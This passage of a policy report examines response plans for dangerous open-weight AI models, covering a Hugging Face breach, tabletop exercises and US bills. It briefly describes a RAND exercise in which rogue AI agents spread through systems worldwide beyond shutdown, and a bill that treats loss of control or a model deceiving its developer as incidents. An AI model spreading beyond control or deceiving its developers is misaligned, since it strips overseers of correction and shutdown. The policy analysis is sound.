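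Delangue drew a broader conclusion, telling Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" and that attackers ignore safeguards anyway. His company depends on open models, so he has an interest in this argument, but he is drawing on real experience. SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, also considers the blocked requests more important for other security chiefs than the break-in.

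However, a closed provider that had prepared could have solved part of the problem. OpenAI had a trusted access programme for vetted defenders but added Hugging Face only after the breach. If Hugging Face had already been a member, its staff might have been able to use OpenAI's models for the analysis, though they would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

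The breach complicates any plan to withdraw an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 was useful to defenders because it examined malicious code without refusing, which would also make it useful to an attacker. A takedown would have hindered defenders who needed a copy that week, though not a team that already had one. A response plan could let approved security teams download the model after the public page closes.

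OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the closed models involved, a research prototype, and cut off its own researchers' access to it. It could do this because it had never released the weights.

A takedown would depend most on Hugging Face, which was also the victim of the intrusion. The company found no sign that the intruder had tampered with its public models, but its teams were working around the clock. If someone had urgently reported a dangerous model that week, the same people would have had to divide their attention between the report and the intrusion. A hub's response plan therefore needs to include someone outside the security team who can remove a model.

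## What exercises and emergency research say about planning and improvising

None of the withdrawals so far involved a threat to many lives. Evidence on how officials would handle a graver case comes mostly from tabletop exercises, in which participants play ministers or executives and discuss what to do as news of an invented crisis arrives in stages. Girven, of the American research institute RAND, reports that one team there ran 52 sessions in a year, using nine scenarios about advanced AI.

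### An exercise with an open-weight model

RAND Europe, the UK's AISI and the Canadian institute Mila ran an exercise that clearly included an open-weight model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has funded and publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a failure and damaging a national asset, but the ministers can still put pressure on it. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards, and the ministers lose that leverage.

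The officials lost time deciding whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed a threshold beforehand. They also had no assessment of how exposed power grids, hospitals and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't work out what to protect first. International talks moved too slowly to help. The officials found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning or silence.

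Governments could prepare for all of these problems even if they cannot recall any copies of the model. A threshold is the trigger in the first of the six tests of a response plan, and an assessment of hospitals' defences is useful whichever model attackers choose. The government's reliance on the developer's account of the risks was another obstacle in the exercise, but it should be a smaller one with open-weight models because AISI can test them itself.

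### Other exercises

Three further exercises dealt with cyberattacks and engineered viruses. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, asked players to advise the US president during an attack by AI agents that nobody controlled. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, based their exercise on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, describe an exercise at the Munich Security Conference with players from several countries, including China.

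| Exercise | Players | Scenario | Main obstacle or disagreement | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir and colleagues | Three groups of 15–20 officials | Criminals use AI for cyberattacks | Whether this was a national crisis | Yes, in the second turn |
| Smith and colleagues | Four groups, usually of 10–16 | Rogue AI agents attack computer systems | Who was behind the attack | Not established |
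| Shenk and colleagues | 119 people in ten sessions | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic | Whether to restrict models or pursue particular groups | Not established |
| Severance and colleagues | 14 senior leaders and experts | Extremists engineer a virus with AI tools | No official international forum for coordination | Not established |

In Smith and colleagues' game, players first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. After about a week of game time, they learned that AI agents were spreading through computer systems around the world. Many thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. They wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down the affected systems, and said the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities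 that such a plan required.

That second turn resembles the problem of permanent copies, because nobody could remove the agents from every machine. With an open-weight model, investigators would also have to identify which version the attackers used, without records from the developer.

In the Munich exercise, doctors first detect the outbreak in mid-July, at about 55,000 cases. Four weeks later there are more than 360,000, and investigators have confirmed that an extremist group used AI tools to design the virus. A response plan that began only when someone traced the harm to a model would have started a month late. Taking the model down at that point might have hindered imitators, but it would not have affected the virus already spreading, which went on to kill 60 million people in the scenario. The group had obtained its equipment and synthetic DNA by posing as a biotechnology start-up,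 so a supplier that checked its customers more carefully might have stopped the attack, whatever model the group had.

Players in Shenk and colleagues' exercise gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Once a model's weights are public, much of that disagreement disappears, because restricting the model is largely no longer possible.

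Another RAND exercise shows a danger of improvising under pressure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that the more aggressive responses would have meant bypassing normal government processes. An American official who hurriedly threatened a hub might similarly create the First Amendment problem that an approved script would avoid.

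Companies have also rehearsed with the US government. In June 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 specialists from agencies and industry to practise responding to a security incident involving an AI system. That exercise and a second one in September helped shape CISA's 2025 playbook. Both exercises and the playbook dealt with situations closer to an ordinary cyber incident than to the discovery that a public model gives serious uplift.

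The four exercises in the table all begin with an attack or an outbreak, so they reveal little about the situation in which leadership is least clear, when a laboratory has an alarming result but nobody has been hurt yet. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a scenario study of the US government, comes closer. It includes a case in which a company is about to release a powerful model's weights and officials can still ask it to wait. Asking would no longer help two months after release.

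The players' requests for more planning are also limited evidence that plans help, because one of the questions behind RAND's American exercises was which playbooks the players thought somebody needed to write. These sessions did not compare groups that had a plan with groups that had none, so they are better evidence of particular obstacles, such as the missing threshold, than of how much a plan would help. Organisers could test that directly by giving half of the groups a short plan for an open-weight model and timing how long each group took to contact a hub.

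### Describing the first attack before it happens

Researchers can also work through a possible attack in writing. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

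Stephen Casper, a co-author who also led the earlier work on open-weight risk management, explained part of the reasoning to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The group defines a major event by the casualty and damage thresholds in frontier AI laws such as California's. Casper expects the attackers to use either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

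That forecast covers almost everything except well-protected closed models, so it doesn't help a government choose which case to prepare for. The choice matters because after an attack with an open-weight model, the next group can use the same files. Casper hopes the study will speed up an informed discussion after a first attack, so that people can prevent a second or third. With open weights, they may have less time for that discussion.

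Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dark Speculation* against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. They propose adapting a method from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the federal government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the time, the wind and the amount of explosive. For AI, one team would write scenarios in similar detail, and separate insurance specialists would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants the federal government to run such an exercise for the most severe AI risks.

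This method produces estimates of loss, which could be badly wrong for an event with no precedent. The detail in a scenario may be more useful than the estimates. If a scenario specified the model, the hosting companies and the time of night, its writers would have to find out who answers the phone at each company.

### Whether rehearsed plans reduce losses

Businesses have kept plans for cyber incidents for decades, but good evidence that the plans work is scarce. The best-known figures come from the *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, which the Ponemon Institute researches and IBM funds. The 2022 edition covered 550 organisations that had suffered a breach. Those with a response team and a regularly tested plan lost $3.26 million on average, 45% less than the $5.92 million lost by those with neither. IBM sells incident response services, so it benefits when companies believe this result.

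The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. In the 2023 edition, which covered 553 organisations, those with high levels of planning and testing lost $1.49 million less than those with low levels. A separate analysis in the same edition linked planning and testing to costs about $232,000 below those of the average breach.

Neither figure measures the effect of the plan alone. A company that rehearses its plan probably also keeps good backups, watches its network closely and employs experienced staff. All of these reduce losses, so a simple comparison overstates the plan's effect.

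The bias can also make planning look harmful, because a bank that criminals attack every day has more reason to plan than a bakery and may still suffer more breaches. Woods and Böhme reviewed this kind of research in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021) and showed how simple comparisons can make security spending appear to cause breaches. The result changes when researchers account for how exposed each organisation is and how often criminals target it.

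A study of operating-room teams provides a fairer test, but of a narrower kind of plan. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Arriaga and colleagues reported putting 17 teams through a total of 106 simulated emergencies, with each team handling some using a written checklist and others from memory. The teams missed 6% of the essential steps with the checklist and 23% without it. Better management cannot explain the difference, because the same teams worked both ways.

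Surgeons already know which steps save a patient whose heart stops, but nobody has an established way to deal with a dangerous public model. Still, anyone could list some of the steps today, such as calling the hubs, asking hosts to preserve their records and warning software makers. People forget such steps under stress. The trial supports writing them down, but it doesn't show that a document would help anyone judge the evidence of danger.

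The savings reported in the breach surveys apply less well to open-weight models. A company may be able to end a breach by disconnecting its machines, changing its passwords and restoring its files, but a developer has no equivalent way to end the danger from an open-weight model it has released. Rehearsal could still help the developer reach the right people sooner, but nobody has measured by how much.

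### New York in September 2001

Sociologists who study disasters tend to be wary of detailed plans. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in 1963, distinguished planning for a disaster from managing one, and compared planning to strategy and management to tactics. He argued that good planning did not guarantee good management. He saw planning as a continuing process in which people learn about each other's work, and the written document as a small part of it. He thought plans should set out general principles, since the details of the next disaster would be different.

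On this view, a developer could write a document that passes most of the six tests and still be badly prepared. A contact list is of limited use if the people on it have never spoken and do not know what the others can do.

Kendra and Wachtendorf studied a case in which responders lost much of what their plans relied on. New York City ran its emergency operations centre, where agencies coordinate during a crisis, from 7 World Trade Center. Staff evacuated the building on the morning of 11 September 2001, and it collapsed that afternoon. The staff moved first to the police academy and within days had built a much larger centre on Pier 92, on the Hudson River. The city had already arranged to use the pier on 12 September for an exercise in handing out medicine after a biological attack.

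Nobody had a plan for losing the centre in this way. But the staff knew how it worked, which agencies needed a place in it and what information each would want. Many of them had also worked together in earlier emergencies and exercises. Kendra and Wachtendorf explain in *Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster* (2003) that the organisation survived the loss of its building because its people kept their knowledge and relationships.

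On the same day, ferries, tugs and private boats carried several hundred thousand people away from Lower Manhattan without a plan. The captains knew the harbour and were used to working around one another. Kendra and Wachtendorf therefore treat preparation and improvisation as complements. Preparation gives people the skills, equipment and contacts they use to improvise a response to whatever the planners missed. Hugging Face's staff could improvise during the 2026 breach because they already had the hardware and expertise to run an open model.

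Improvisation worked less well on the morning of the attacks, when people had only minutes, than it did over the several days in which staff rebuilt an operations centre. The official inquiry found that police and fire commanders did not share information effectively, and that many firefighters in the North Tower did not hear or understand the order to leave. Nobody could create a working link between the two departments while a building was failing.

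An open-weight emergency would probably need both planning and improvisation. Working out how to defend against an unfamiliar use of a model could take weeks, and specialists would have to invent much of the response. The first calls to model hubs and hosts need to be planned in advance, because downloads continue while people look for a telephone number.

New York's responders also had the advantage of working in one city, under one mayor, with a shared goal. A response to a model like Kimi K3 might involve a Chinese developer, an American hub, British testers and several competing hosts, some of whom would suspect the others' motives. If improvisation depends on familiarity, someone would have to help these groups get to know one another before an emergency.

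### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues that some plans are worse than useless. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans for events that nobody knew how to control. Examples include plans to clean up a huge oil spill at sea and to evacuate American cities before a nuclear war.

The oil companies in Alaska's Prince William Sound had a plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989 and spilled more than that, the barge for carrying the response equipment was out of service, and help arrived many hours later than planned. Better maintenance would have got the equipment there sooner. But the plan also called for recovering most of the oil, which no known method had ever achieved for a spill of that size in open water.

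Clarke explains that planners make such promises believable by comparing an unprecedented event with a familiar one. Those preparing for nuclear war, for instance, treated evacuating a city as a larger version of evacuating before a hurricane. Many probably believed in their plans. The plans helped persuade regulators and the public that experts had the danger under control, which made it easier to continue the dangerous activity.

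*The Closing Window* (2026) gives reasons to doubt any promise a developer might make to "recall" an open-weight model, as if it were a faulty car, or to "contain" an incident, as it could on its own servers. If a catastrophically dangerous model became public, it would very likely be small enough to run on computers that no government monitors. Even if the developer had shared the weights with only a few people, verifying that none of them had made further copies would be extremely difficult.

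Microsoft's promise to keep VibeVoice's code offline until nobody could misuse it came close to being a fantasy document, though it did little harm. The danger would be greater if a company's board approved the release of a dangerous model because the directors had seen a convincing plan to recall it.

But Clarke's argument applies to promises of control, which much disaster planning doesn't involve. A city can decide beforehand which hospitals will take people injured in an earthquake, even though it can't stop the earthquake. Similarly, a developer can decide in advance whom to call and who will warn software makers, while assuming that attackers will keep their copies of the model.

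A response can be worthwhile even if it doesn't contain the AI model. Carpenter and colleagues describe a simple insurance model in which total losses are the sum of the losses from each catastrophic event. If r is the expected number of attacks a year and L is the average loss from each, the expected yearly loss is r × L. Suppose that r is 1 and L is $1 billion. A takedown that prevented 5% of the attacks would save an expected $50 million a year. Early warnings that reduced the average loss by 30% would save $300 million, even if no copies of the AI model were removed. These percentages are invented, and in reality the takedown could save more than the warnings.

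An early warning, like the extra time gained from a takedown, is likely to help more against cyberattacks than against biological threats, where a new vaccine would take months at best.

Developers are less likely to write a fantasy document if they promise only what they can rehearse. The developer of Muse Spark Open could promise to ask all eleven services that carried the model on its first day to suspend it within two hours, and test that promise with a drill on a Sunday night. It couldn't use a drill to show that it had contained the model on thousands of strangers' computers.

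## Proposals to require a response plan before open release

A law could require developers to have a response plan, and to test it in a drill, before they publish a model's weights. Few people have proposed exactly this. Most proposals concern testing before release, releasing in stages or reporting incidents afterwards. These measures can all help, but a developer could comply with every one of them and still not know whom to contact at a hub that hosts the model.

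### Who has asked for a plan

The plainest demand came in a December 2024 article that urged AI companies to prepare for severe incidents after release (Tech Policy Press, 2024). The article found no detailed, actionable response plan in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. It recommended that companies settle roles and communication channels in advance, and that governments and standards bodies work with them on response plans. But it judged the available tools to be "minimal or non-existent" for open models and advised companies to keep strict control of their weights, so it mostly argues for plans at closed developers.

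Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, goes further by proposing to put the duty into law. Before deploying a frontier model publicly, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model does not pose national security risks. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency would coordinate an emergency response if needed. The agency could then investigate and order all relevant companies to improve their safety procedures.

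Ortega's definition of an incident would be very useful for open weights because the reporting laws in California and Europe mostly apply only after someone has been hurt. Under Ortega's rule, a laboratory could set off a response by showing that a retrained model helps beginners make a virus, which would weaken the developer's case. Ortega took the idea from nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where American rules also cover near misses. The containment phase fits open models less well, since neither the company nor the agency controls the copies. The 24 hours start only when the company learns of the problem, so outsiders would need a way to report it, as Ortega acknowledges.

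*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends a "staged-release playbook" that mainly covers who can get a model at release, rather than how to respond if it is later found dangerous. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as biomedical databases vet the people who use their records. Other users might work with it in a closed test environment without access to the weights. The think tank asks national security agencies, more than developers, to set up incident response teams.

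AISI also lists staged release among its tools, alongside halting downloads and replacing a harmful model. It has written an example checklist of questions for summarising how a developer managed the risks of an open release. The checklist is a good way to expose gaps, but a developer with no plan can still complete it by saying so.

### What the bills would require

Congress came closest to requiring a response plan with the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how it identifies and responds to a "critical safety incident". An independent auditor would check the developer's compliance each year.

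The bill leaves the content of that response to officials, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). They could probably use those requirements to mandate emergency contacts and a yearly drill for open-weight models without any change to the bill. The bill also treats publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had assessed a model for use on its own servers could not rely on that assessment alone when it released the weights.

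However, the bill's definition of an incident, like California's, would not cover the discovery of a dangerous ability. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and that three of the definition's four triggers require no harm. Those three cover theft of or tampering with the weights, loss of control of the model, and a model that deceives its developer.

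The bill would also exclude most of the open models discussed so far. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The earlier estimates put gpt-oss-120b at about a twelfth of that, and Kimi K3 at between a twelfth and a sixth. The framework duty applies only to developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend the bill to a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

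*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders requiring developers to suspend or restrict their models. For an open-weight model, such an order could close the developer's download page and paid service. As described, the orders would go to developers, so hubs and hosting companies would still have to decide for themselves whether to act.

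Three newer proposals were before Congress in early December, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also promises safety frameworks, incident reporting, fines and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".
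- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent organisations to check the developers.

SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the duties it creates would start after 18 months. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, an open model could match today's best closed models well before then. The Trump administration already runs what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system, but it has not published the rules, so it is unclear which models they cover.

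Other bills each address one part of the problem. A 2025 bill would bar developers from deploying a covered model, including through open-source release, unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

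The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). No developer can do that to a copy on someone else's computer, so applying the rule literally to open-weight models would effectively ban the release of the most powerful ones.

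| Proposal | Main demand | Response plan | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Policy Press | Preparation for incidents after release | Yes | Few tools; advises control of weights |
| Ortega | Safety argument and 24-hour notice | Partly; the agency coordinates | Not established |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Release in tiers | Mainly for government agencies | Yes |
| AISI | Several tools and a checklist | Withdrawal and replacement are options | Yes |
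| FRONTIER Act, July | Published framework, audits, reports | Yes, for defined incidents | Release can require a new assessment |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside evaluation | Not established | Not established |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluation and standards | Not established | Not established |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Not established | Not established |
| 2025 evaluation bill | Federal evaluation | Not established | Yes |
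| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut models down | An ability more than a plan | Not established |

### What a workable requirement would contain

A good requirement would list items that a reviewer can check in a few days. The six tests of a response plan can be turned into such items with little change.

| Test | What the developer would file | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Findings that would overturn the case for release | Compare them with the developer's own test results |
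| Standard of evidence | Institutes whose warning is enough for temporary action | Ask the institutes whether they have agreed |
| Named decision-maker | A post and a deputy, reachable at any hour | Call on a Sunday night |
| Contact list | Emergency numbers at launch partners, agencies and major software makers | Call a sample |
| Actions approved in advance | Hiding files, asking hosts to suspend service, warning defenders | Read the agreements with hubs and hosts |
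| Rehearsal | A timed drill before release, then one a year | Watch it |

The developer should file the plan, because it knows what it tested and where it will publish. It could give the regulator the names and exact thresholds in confidence and publish a summary. It should also give the hubs the fingerprints of its files. AISI describes further methods, such as watermarks in the weights, that could help trace altered copies. People can defeat these with some effort, and AISI thinks the main obstacle to using them is integrating them into the platforms that distribute models. A filing requirement would give hubs a reason to integrate them.

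In the United States, the natural reviewer is CAISI or an independent organisation like those that MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on. Limited capacity is a common weakness of such schemes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. Checking a response plan takes far less time than testing a model for dangerous biological capabilities, so a small staff could keep up, but the reviewer should still have the power to refuse approval.

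Deciding which models to cover is harder. A computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be easy to apply but would have missed gpt-oss and probably Kimi K3. A better rule would depend on what a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm. A much lower computing threshold could serve as a first filter to determine who has to test for this. Any model that came close to a danger threshold would need a plan, whoever made it. People who repackage a model or strip out its refusals could not realistically each file a plan, so the plan for the original model should include the known accounts that distribute modified copies.

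A regulator can delay a release until the developer fixes an inadequate plan, but it loses that option once the model is released. Suppose a developer fails its yearly drill because three of its eleven contacts have changed jobs. Ordering it to withdraw the model would be excessive and wouldn't retrieve the copies already downloaded. A more proportionate response would be to give the developer 30 days to correct the list, then fine it and put a hold on its next open release if it misses the deadline.

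### Plans as a condition of release

The main argument for requiring a plan before release is that the developer then has more reason to make one and is better able to do so. The regulator can still refuse permission, and the hub can refuse to host the model. The developer's engineers are still on the project, and it is already negotiating with the companies that will distribute the model. A year later, the team may have moved on, the company may have closed, or it may have stopped maintaining the model, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

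Some preparations must be made before release, such as adding an emergency suspension clause to the licence. The developer can also keep a clean record of the original files before modified versions appear, and decide who has the authority to withdraw a model that two companies built together.

A sceptic could reply that this preparation may only speed up the takedown of a file that attackers already have. Nobody has tried such a plan, so there is no direct evidence that it would reduce the harm from a dangerous open model.

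How much a plan could help depends, as with takedowns, on the kind of danger. In a case like the Firefox exploits, a private warning two days earlier would clearly be useful. If a competent group already has a model to coach it through making a virus, a plan could do little beyond alerting health agencies and DNA suppliers, perhaps too late. The argument for requiring a plan is therefore fairly good for cyber dangers and much weaker for the worst biological ones.

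### Holding back the most dangerous models

Many people would rather prevent the release in those worst cases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out part of this position in a statement published by the company in late July 2026, during the dispute over Chinese models. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposes that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

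Amodei worries about discovering a model's dangers late mainly because of an imbalance in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence takes years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. If that is right, a plan for alerting people after a danger is found cannot make up for having published the model.

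The statement doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails its tests. *Beyond the Binary* argues that a model that cannot be released safely must not be released at all, and AISI lists withholding the weights of high-risk models as a strong defence.

Critics doubt Anthropic's motive. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) argues that the company wants to ban everything that makes such models good, and notes that it has never released one. Anthropic does stand to gain if its open competitors face delays. But Amodei would apply the tests to closed models too, including Anthropic's own, and would exempt start-ups' and universities' less capable models. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to have someone else run the tests, but it isn't evidence against the biological argument.

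A more serious objection is that testing cannot find everything. A developer that passes every test in good faith could still need a plan three months later. Requiring a plan addresses the dangers that were not visible before release.

Staged release might catch a few more dangers before the weights are published. As an illustration, if outsiders take an average of 16 weeks to discover a serious danger once they can use a model, and discovery times are exponentially distributed, the chance of finding the danger within T weeks is 1 − e^(−T/16). Outsiders would find about 12% of such dangers during a two-week delay like the one Z.ai imposed on GLM-5.3, provided they could use the model during the delay. They would find about 53% during twelve weeks of hosted access before the weights were published.

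Those figures are generous, because people using a model through a company's servers usually can't retrain it freely, and retraining would reveal some of the dangers. Twelve weeks is also a long commercial delay when open models trail closed ones by only a few months. Such a delay may be worth imposing on the few models that come close to a danger threshold, but not on every release.

### Preparing for models from any source

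One objection to any national rule is that the next dangerous model may come from another country. On this view, governments should assume that capable open models will appear regardless of what they require of their own companies, and should focus on defences. A hospital with well-maintained software is safer against an attacker using any model, including a stolen one or a closed one whose safeguards have failed.

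AISI treats the four to seven months by which open models lag behind closed ones as time for defenders to use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses, before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* recommends that cyber and biosecurity agencies prepare teams for AI-enabled attacks, train with other countries, and tighten checks on laboratory equipment and the materials needed for biological or chemical weapons.

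Strengthening defences is probably the best use of the next few months. Nobody in the debate seriously opposes it, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Hospitals and water companies often take longer than seven months to replace old software. Defenders also need to know which abilities to expect. The developer has much of that knowledge, so a response plan should include warning the right people.

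Regulators could also use the gap between closed and open models. When a closed model first crosses a danger threshold, they can expect an open one to follow, so it would be sensible to give open-weight developers and hubs four months from that point to have their plans ready.

### Whether foreign developers would comply

Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open models, so a requirement that applied only to American and European developers would leave much of the danger unaddressed. It might also make the problem slightly worse if developers moved their releases to the country with the weakest requirements.

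Asking developers for a response plan is easier than asking them for a test. A plan reveals no training methods and need not delay a release by more than a few days. Z.ai has already accepted a two-week delay for safety work on GLM-5.3, so Chinese developers are sometimes willing to accept a longer delay than a plan would require. The July FRONTIER Act would cover any developer operating in American interstate or foreign commerce that met its size thresholds. This could include a foreign company, though a fine would be harder to enforce in Beijing.

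A requirement on model hubs would be a better way to reach foreign developers. Moonshot and Z.ai want customers abroad, and many of those customers use Hugging Face. If the hub had to have a response plan before listing a highly capable model, foreign developers would have a commercial reason to provide one. If they refused, the hub could still write its own, though without the developer's knowledge of the model. It could decide who will hide the files and which copies to look for, and hosting companies could do the same for their services.

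A developer could avoid the hub by publishing through ModelScope or a file-sharing network. It would lose some users, and developers of the most popular models would be the least likely to leave. But a hub rule works only as long as the hub remains worth using. If the hub required months of tests and legal opinions, more developers would publish elsewhere.

Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation with China may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons. If so, emergency contacts seem easier to start with than a shared test, because they wouldn't require either government to let the other inspect its companies' models.

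### Small developers and concentrated power

The industry letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, makes the broadest case against new restrictions. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft coordinated the letter and 235 companies signed it. The letter argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be breached, be misused or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. It says that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure" and weakens competition. It also argues that open models let a wide community examine how they behave, find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

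The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes this a practical concern. Any rule that pushed smaller developers out of open release would make more users depend on companies that can cut them off. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance made a similar appeal in December, stressing that businesses across many industries benefit from the lower cost of open models.

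The letter opposes bans and broad limits, so a company could sign it and still accept a duty to keep a response plan. Its argument about outside scrutiny even supports such a duty, because researchers who find dangers need somewhere to report them. Those who find a flaw in open-source software tell its maintainers, who publish a fix that users are keen to install, but there may be nobody to tell when an open model is found to help people make a weapon.

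Unlike the letter, Amodei also doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In July, an open model helped Hugging Face's staff investigate a break-in, which supports the letter's view. In biology, broad access may well help attackers more. Evidence about the particular model is more useful than a general answer, and both sides say they want such evidence.

Compliance costs are easier to estimate. Suppose that writing a plan and keeping it current takes six months of one person's work each year, at $20,000 a month, and that drills cost another $30,000. The total is $150,000 a year. A developer that barely met the July bill's spending threshold of $1 billion over three years would spend about 0.05% of its yearly AI budget on the plan. A university group with $2 million a year would spend 7.5%, which might well persuade it not to release its model. These are rough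 guesses, and legal fees could easily double the total.

The July bill exempts developers by size, which would protect the university group but also excuse a small company with a dangerous model. Exempting them by capability avoids that problem, provided the initial test is cheap. Hubs could also offer a shared plan, with a standard contact list and a duty officer who acts for many small developers. A three-person company would then need to supply little more than its phone numbers and the findings that would make it reconsider the model.

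### Whether a filed plan would make risky releases easier

A requirement could backfire by reassuring the people who approve releases, which is Clarke's worry about fantasy documents applied to a government form.

The danger is greater if regulators count the plan as a safety measure. The July FRONTIER Act defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under such a test, a developer could argue that its response plan lowers the risk enough to justify release.

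The reassurance that a required plan provides could cancel its benefit by encouraging more dangerous releases. Let s be the share of harm that a plan prevents for each dangerous release, and g the proportional increase in the number of dangerous releases that the requirement encourages. The requirement multiplies total harm by (1 + g)(1 − s), so it helps only if g is less than s/(1 − s). If plans prevent 10% of the harm, one extra dangerous release for every nine (about 11%) would cancel the benefit. If plans prevent 30%, it would take three extra releases for every seven (about 43%).

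Nobody knows how much harm a plan would prevent or how many extra dangerous releases the requirement would encourage. Companies already publish capable models without any visible plan for copies they do not control, which suggests that the lack of one rarely holds them back. The requirement would mainly encourage releases by cautious companies that might otherwise keep a model closed, as Meta did with Muse Wonder. Extra releases matter most when a plan can prevent little of the harm. If a plan could prevent only 2% of the harm from a biological catastrophe, one extra dangerous release for every fifty would be enough to cancel the requirement's benefit.

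Regulators could remove much of this risk by not counting the plan in a model's favor when they decide whether to allow its release. The developer would have to show that the model was acceptable even if every attempt to withdraw it failed, and would still have to file the plan. Car safety rules work similarly, in that a car with bad brakes fails inspection even if there is a hospital nearby.
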